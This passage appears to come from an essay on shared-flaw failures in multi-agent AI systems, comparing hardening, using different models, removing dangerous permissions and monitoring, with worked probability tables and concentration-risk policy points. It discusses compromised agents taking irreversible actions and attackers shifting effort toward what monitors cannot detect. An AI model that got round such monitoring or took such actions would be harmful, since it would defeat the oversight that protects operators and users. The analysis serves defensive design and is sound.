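Agents that neither share a model nor pass on an attack might still fail together if they defer to one another more in a crisis. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent adds to its own harm a fraction w of the average harm among the others, which multiplies the group's average by 1/(1 − w). If w rises from 0.1 on an ordinary day to 0.6 in a crisis, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 2.5 for every agent at once. They call the rise in w a conjecture that no experiment has tested. They cite a trading experiment in which language models followed their own information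 61 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 51 percent for human professionals, so deference may be low under normal conditions.

### Hardening or diversity with the same money

A small model shows how a developer might compare the two defences. Three agents vote, and the majority decides. With probability c, an attack exploits a flaw that all three share, and they all fail. Otherwise each agent fails independently with probability a. The break probability is then

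c + (1 − c)(3a² − 2a³).

Suppose c starts at 5 percent, and the developer's budget covers either hardening all three agents, which halves a, or moving them to three different models, which cuts c to 1 percent. Using different models also raises a by a quarter, because the developer has less time to test and adjust each one. These numbers are invented to show where the better choice changes. The table gives break probabilities in percent, including those for the same agents under the other two rules.

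| Rule | Starting a | No change | Harden all three | Use different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 20 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 16.5 |
| Majority | 5 | 5.7 | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Any one can act | 20 | 51.4 | 30.7 | 58.2 |
| Any one can act | 5 | 18.5 | 11.9 | 18.4 |
| All must agree | 20 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| All must agree | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

With a majority vote and weak agents, about two-thirds of the risk comes from the agents' separate flaws, so hardening is much better than using different models, which makes the system slightly easier to break. With stronger agents, the shared flaw accounts for 5.0 of the 5.7 points of risk, and hardening against separate flaws can't remove it. Hardening and using different models are equally good when a starts at about 10.6 percent.

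If any one agent can act alone, hardening is the better defence in both cases. For the stronger agents, switching to different models costs money and leaves the risk almost unchanged, because the extra individual failures cancel the benefit of removing most of the shared failures. If all the agents must agree, using different models is the better defence in both cases.

A developer can also compare smaller reductions in a, each agent's individual failure rate, and in c. Under majority voting, lowering a by one percentage point reduces the risk about as much as lowering c by one point when a is 20 percent, but only about a quarter as much when a is 5 percent. Under the "any one" rule with a at 5 percent, lowering a by one point reduces the risk three times as much as lowering c by one point. The better purchase is the one that reduces the risk more per dollar. As with hardening the weakest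 agent first, the best use of the next dollar can change once the developer has fixed the largest problem.

Diversity can also require a minimum amount of spending before it helps. If the developer replaces only one of the three voters, the other two still share the flaw and form a majority, so the replacement gives no protection against that flaw until the developer replaces a second voter.

For simplicity, the model assumes that a flaw affects either one agent or all three. Real flaws may affect just two, which is enough to break a majority. The model also treats attacks as a random sample. If an attacker reuses whatever works, c is better understood as the probability that the attacker finds any shared flaw.

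### Limiting what a compromised agent can do

A developer could also remove a dangerous ability from an agent, for example by revoking its permission to delete a database. Nagaraj and Lee call this prevention. Unlike hardening and diversity, it reduces the damage an agent can do once an attack succeeds. Apart from a small baseline, the irreversible harm in their model is proportional to g(1 − s), where g is the share of agents exposed to a common flaw and s is the share of the dangerous ability removed. Halving g through diversity therefore helps as much as removing half the ability, and doing both leaves a quarter of this harm.

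They are more sceptical of detection, at least for irreversible actions. They assume that an attacker has a fixed amount of effort and shifts it toward whatever the monitors can't detect. In one example, the developer divides a budget between detection and prevention. The best share for detection is about a quarter against an attacker with a capability of 1 on their scale, and zero once the capability passes 2.46.

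That result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the formula, the worst attacks become more harmful as detection spending rises, and prevention is especially effective against them. Some attackers would probably give up when monitoring improved, instead of moving all their effort elsewhere. The safer conclusion is that monitoring is a poor substitute for removing permissions that an agent doesn't need.

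### What it costs to keep agents different

Diversity adds ongoing work because a team must repeat much of its security work for each additional model. With a fixed budget, this can leave each model weaker. Suppose a team can run 3,000 test attacks, and a flaw appears in one out of every 1,000 attempts on average. If the team runs all the tests on one model, it has about a 5 percent chance of missing the flaw. If it spreads them evenly over three models, it has about a 37 percent chance of missing a similar flaw in any given one.

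An agent's safety also depends on its role, so the team has to test each model in every role it might fill. With three roles and one model, there are three pairings to check. If any of three models can fill any role, there are nine pairings and 27 possible systems. If each supplier changes its model four times a year, a team with three suppliers has to repeat the affected tests twelve times a year, compared with four for a team with one supplier. It may also have to maintain different prompts and safety filters for each model, and a fix for one model may not work on the others.

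More suppliers also mean more companies that handle the data and more credentials to protect. If each supplier independently has a 1 percent chance per year of a breach that exposes a customer's data, using three suppliers raises the chance of at least one breach to about 3 percent. Confidentiality may therefore follow the "any one" rule, with a breach at a single supplier enough to expose the data, even when the agents' decisions require a majority.

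These costs make it attractive to use a different model only where it can block serious harm. A system could run most of its agents on one strong, well-tested model and require a different model to approve irreversible actions. The developer then maintains one extra model in one role. The approving model still has to see the original evidence.

### Dependence on a few models

A company can choose its own models but has little control over how many other companies use them. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, attackers put more effort into a shared component as more agents depend on it. In one example, the probability of an attack is K/2,000, where K is the number of agents that depend on the component, so it rises from 3 percent with 60 agents to 5 percent with 100. Each new customer slightly raises the risk for all the others but has no reason to take that into account. Nagaraj and Lee therefore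 favour limits on concentration or charges that rise with it. They also want financial regulators to supervise the makers of widely used models directly, as some already do with other technology suppliers that many banks depend on.

The income from a popular component can also pay for better protection. In the threshold example, each additional agent makes the shared attack worth another $10,000. If the income from that agent let the provider raise the cost of an attack by at least as much, growth would not make the component a more attractive target. The model leaves out this advantage of a large provider because it keeps the cost of an attack fixed while K rises. Whether providers invest that much in security is an empirical question, and even a costly attack may appeal to someone who wants disruption more than profit.

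Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this dependence in the second *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts. Applications in health care, finance and education rely on a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, so one vulnerability could cause failures in several sectors at once. They warn that separately developed models may also share vulnerabilities, because they appear to process information in similar ways. The report makes no policy recommendations. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that there was little research on predicting or mitigating such single points of failure.

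Bengio and colleagues also point out that fixing a problem after deployment disrupts the services that rely on the model. A company with a second model already tested and running could switch to it during the repair, if the second model does not have the same flaw.
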